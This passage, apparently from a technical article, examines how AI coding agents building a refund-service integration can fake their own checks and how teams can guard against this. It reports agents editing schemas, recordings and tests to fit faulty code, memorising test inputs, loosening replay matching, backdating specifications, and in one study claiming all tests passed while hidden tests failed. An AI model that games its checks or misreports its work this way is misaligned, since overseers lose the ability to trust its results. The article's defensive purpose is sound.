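| Schema | A generator lists the fields the client sends | The agent drafts a schema for a typical refund service | The agent adds `amount_cents` |
| Contract | A generator copies the client's request | The agent guesses the provider's response | The agent drops the exact refund amount |
| Recording | The agent writes a cassette by hand to fit the client | The agent invents a plausible reply | The agent records again with version B, so the saved request matches |
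| Simulated service | A model imitates whatever the client expects | The agent builds what it remembers of the service | The agent makes `amount_cents` another name for `amount` |

It isn't clear how often this happens. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier reports of agents that edited expected values or deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code. Its large comparison of pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) didn't establish whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. Nobody seems to have counted how often agents edit schemas or recordings.

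### What an agent-written contract can add

An agent can also write a reference deliberately, as a step towards better tests. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, tested this at Google. Their contracts aren't files of example requests like Pact's. They list, in ordinary language, what must be true before and after each function runs, and which of these conditions have no test yet. The experiment worked like this:

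1. The researchers collected 90 old bugs from Google's production code, together with the fixes.
2. They gave an agent the fixed code without its tests, and without any information about the bug.
3. One agent wrote tests directly. The other wrote a contract first and then the tests. Both used Gemini 3 Flash and the same tools.
4. The researchers ran the tests on the fixed code and then on the old, faulty code. A bug counted as detected if the tests passed on the fixed code and failed on the faulty code.

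Each agent made five attempts per bug.

| | Tests only | Contract first | *p* (McNemar's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs detected with one attempt | 36.9% | 41.1% | 0.31 |
| Bugs detected with five attempts | 53.4% | 63.2% | 0.035 |

McNemar's test uses only the bugs that one agent detected and the other missed. With five attempts, both agents detected 45 bugs, the contract-first agent alone detected 12, and the other agent alone detected 3. If the agents were equally good, each of these 15 bugs would be equally likely to be detected by either agent, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time. Tufano and colleagues ran the test for every number of attempts from one to five and found a significant difference only for four and five. The contract-first agent also used 38% more tokens. The improvement is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin.

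A larger model then judged whether each contract contained the condition that the bug had violated. The contracts did for 61.1% of bugs with one attempt, and for 78.9% with five. When the contract contained the condition, the tests detected the bug in 54.9% of runs, compared with 19.4% when it didn't. Some of this gap presumably comes from bugs that are easy both to describe and to detect.

The main limitation for integrations is that the agent derived its contract from correct code in step 2. The result shows that such a contract can help protect working code against a later mistake, but not that an agent can find a mistake in the code it is reading, such as the field name in version B. Tufano and colleagues argue that a model can also infer the developer's intent from comments, existing tests and other code that calls the function, but in an agent-built integration, the agent may have written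 all of those too.

A contract of this kind can still help by making assumptions visible. Version E reads only the first page of earlier refunds, so a contract that accurately described its assumption would include "the list contains every earlier refund". A developer who reads that sentence can look it up, but could easily overlook the same assumption in code that simply lacks a loop over the pages. For version C, the contract might state that amounts are in dollars. However, the study measured only whether contracts contained the right condition, and leaves how often they contain false ones to future work.

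The source an agent reads matters more than the fact that an agent wrote the document. In *OOPS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write OpenAPI documents from the source code of 12 services. The documents' F1 scores, which fall if a document omits real items or invents false ones, were above 98% for endpoints and 97% for parameters and responses. A schema made this way is a useful external reference for a client because the server's code determines which fields the service accepts. However, developers building a client for an outside vendor's service rarely have that code.

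### Self-tests that confirm a check without challenging it

An agent that writes its own check will usually test the check too. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works. For each of 222 tasks, such as changing a customer's order or repairing a program, agents had to write a verifier, a program meant to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran the verifiers on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions.

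The score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A verifier that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1:

| | Range across models | GPT-6 Astra (best score) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions accepted | 21.1–70.2% | 67.4% |
| Invalid solutions rejected | 79.2–96.3% | 94.6% |

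Every model was worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. For the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of the rejections of valid solutions came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task.

Yin and colleagues inspected 16 faulty verifiers to find out why the agents hadn't noticed the faults. Each verifier enforced a condition that the task didn't require. In eight cases, the agent had tested its verifier only with solutions that happened to meet the condition, which the researchers call confirmatory self-testing. For a repair to Django, a framework for building websites, one agent tested its verifier with a repair to `query.py` but never with a valid repair that changed an `__init__.py` file. In the other eight cases, the agent never got its verifier to accept any valid solution but submitted the verifier anyway. The researchers chose these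 16 to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common either problem is.

The same thing could happen with the refund client. Suppose the agent writes a program that accepts only the fields `payment` and `amount_cents`. It tries the program on the client's own request, which passes, and on a request without a payment, which fails. Both results are as expected, but the program rejects every correct partial refund. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

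Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition to a requirement and trying other solutions the requirement allows, though they didn't test whether this helps. An easy version for an integration is to run the check on a sample request from the provider's documentation. If the check rejects the sample, either the check or the documentation is wrong.

References from outside can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and discarded 45 because of defects in the source material. For 35 of the 45, the benchmark's own program had counted skipped tests as passes.

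### Pinned schemas and read-only recordings

A build server can fetch the provider's schema before each test run and compare its hash with an approved hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes.

```
curl -o refund-openapi.json "$PROVIDER_SCHEMA_URL"
echo "$APPROVED_HASH  refund-openapi.json" | sha256sum --check
```

The first line overwrites any local edits, so version B fails the schema check again. The second line stops the build if the provider has published a new schema, and someone then reads the changes before approving the new hash. A team that doesn't want its builds to stop can keep the approved copy on the build server and compare it with the provider's once a day. Either way, the address and the hash belong in the server's settings. If they are in the repository, an agent that edits the schema can also update the hash.

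However, an approved copy can become outdated, and an agent may follow it over working code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) measured this for instruction files, which tell agents how to work in a repository. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match an outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. Adding a sentence that made agents follow the existing code prevented the rewrites. That sentence would be bad advice for the refund client, because the existing code is version B. It would be better for the agent to report the conflict and wait for someone to check with the provider.

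Recordings need similar protection. A separate job with the test account's secret key can make them, and the agent's workspace can then include them as read-only files. The best evidence that this helps comes from experiments with ordinary tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tasks whose tests contradicted the written description, so a model could pass only by violating the description. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them and didn't hurt their work on normal tasks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on normal tasks. The models are from 2025, so the rates may have changed.

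Read-only files didn't stop other tricks, such as recognising a particular test input and returning the expected answer. With a recording, the agent could also loosen the matching rules so the replay tool ignores the request body. The settings that control the comparison therefore need the same protection as the recording.

A written instruction such as "never edit the schema" is weaker than a file permission, which works whether or not the agent follows instructions. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested coding agents with and without a one-page rules file and placed a filter in front of a mock service to block forbidden requests. In 5 of 90 steps behind the filter, an agent tried something forbidden, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The filter blocked all five attempts. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file helped, and none of the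 forbidden actions involved editing a schema or recording.

### Separate review of changes to references

If a team has to keep references in the repository, it can require a second person to approve changes to them, since ordinary review may not be enough. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance improvements by coding agents and found 306 cases where the person running the agent also merged the change. In 209 of these, the merge happened within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from anyone. An extra line in a schema could easily get through in a change merged this way.

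The reviewer of a schema change should ask for its source, such as a page of the provider's documentation or a reply from the test account. The file's history is weak evidence because a commit date alone doesn't prove that the schema existed before the client. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, warns that an agent that writes code can also write backdated specifications and rewrite the repository's history. It recommends keeping a record outside the repository, for example in the hosting platform's activity log.

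### Scenarios outside the codebase

StrongDM, whose agents built clones of Okta, Slack and other services, found that the agents took shortcuts such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, adds that an agent can rewrite a test in the codebase to match the code. The team therefore writes "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to do from beginning to end, and often stores them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

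McCarthy gives no figures for how much this helped, but other experiments support the use of hidden tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests of single features. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. They defined the gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the gap was often large. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, since an agent can honestly fail to make several features work together.

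Hidden tests can also expose an agent's misunderstanding. Dhuri's rules file told agents to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, but also to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks didn't ask for these keys, but Codex CLI added them. Its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the rules file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although more than half of the hidden tests failed. Its own tests passed because they contained the same misreading. The 11 steps come from only four repositories, so the rate isn't a reliable estimate.

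In a hidden scenario for the refund client, a customer who paid $100 could ask for $20 back and should receive $20. An agent can't edit this scenario or tailor the client to it. But version B still passes if the scenario runs on the lenient kind of clone described earlier, which accepts `amount_cents`.

#### The Stanford objection

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that at StrongDM no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it, or built the replica it ran on. The article argues that testing is useful because a person who writes a test brings different assumptions from those of the code's author. When an AI system both builds and judges the code, it may miss the same thing in both roles.

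The article somewhat overstates this, since it also says that StrongDM's staff design the specifications and curate the scenarios, which are human contributions to the tests. A human author wouldn't fully solve the problem for an integration either, because a developer who has never read the refund service's documentation could also guess `amount_cents`.

StrongDM also compares its clones with the live services, which is a better reply to the circularity objection. A live service is independent evidence no matter who built the clone, so the comparison isn't circular even when an agent makes it.

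This answers the objection for the facts about the provider that the comparisons cover, if the team keeps the results where the agents can't edit them. It doesn't answer the objection about the judge, because comparisons with Okta or Slack can't settle whether a run "probably satisfies the user". StrongDM could have people judge a sample of the same runs and publish how often they agree with the model, but its account includes no such comparison.

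### When another agent reviews the work

A reviewing agent is another common safeguard. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a system at Salesforce in which a "Skeptic Agent" checks each plan for imagined dependencies before coding starts. Each step of the plan must cite evidence from the repository. After the coding, several agents review the result separately, then examine one another's findings. A judging agent can change a pass to a failure but not the reverse, so a persuasive argument can't override a failed check.

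Pandey distinguishes questions that can be looked up from questions that need a decision. Agents answer the first kind from evidence and send the second kind to a person. In one trial, the agents built a control that disconnects part of an app from its data, and they asked a person only whether disconnecting that part should also clear any fixed text.

The name of a refund field needs to be looked up outside the repository. For Salesforce's feature, an agent could check whether the components existed by looking in the repository, because that is where they were kept. For an outside service, the repository contains only what somebody has written about the service. If version B is already in the repository, a reviewing agent will find `amount_cents` there and may accept it as evidence. The review is external only if the agent consults the provider's schema, documentation or test account.

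Adding more reviewers doesn't replace that evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. By the formula given earlier for correlated tests, the ten judges are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges.

The form of the evidence also affects how well models review changes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which five of six reviewing models rejected fewer acceptable changes when they received official test results instead of unchecked evidence, and two of them then judged every change correctly. In another study it cites, telling two models only that all tests had passed made no significant difference. A reviewer of the refund client should therefore get the provider's record of the test refund, not the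 coding agent's statement that the refund worked.

Versions D and E are harder for a reviewer because their faults are omissions. Version D has no code for keeping a "pending" case open, and version E has none for fetching the next page. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested reviewing models on nine real omissions, showing them only the changed code. Llama-8B accepted all nine, and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. Giving the models the full log of the agent's work didn't solve the problem. Both models caught all 15 omissions in a separate, artificial set when given a correct note of what was missing, up from 7% for Llama-8B and 53% for GPT-4.1. The experiment supplied the notes, so it doesn't show that software can find the omissions by itself. For version D, a simple script could produce much of such a note by reporting which statuses on the provider's list the client never mentions.
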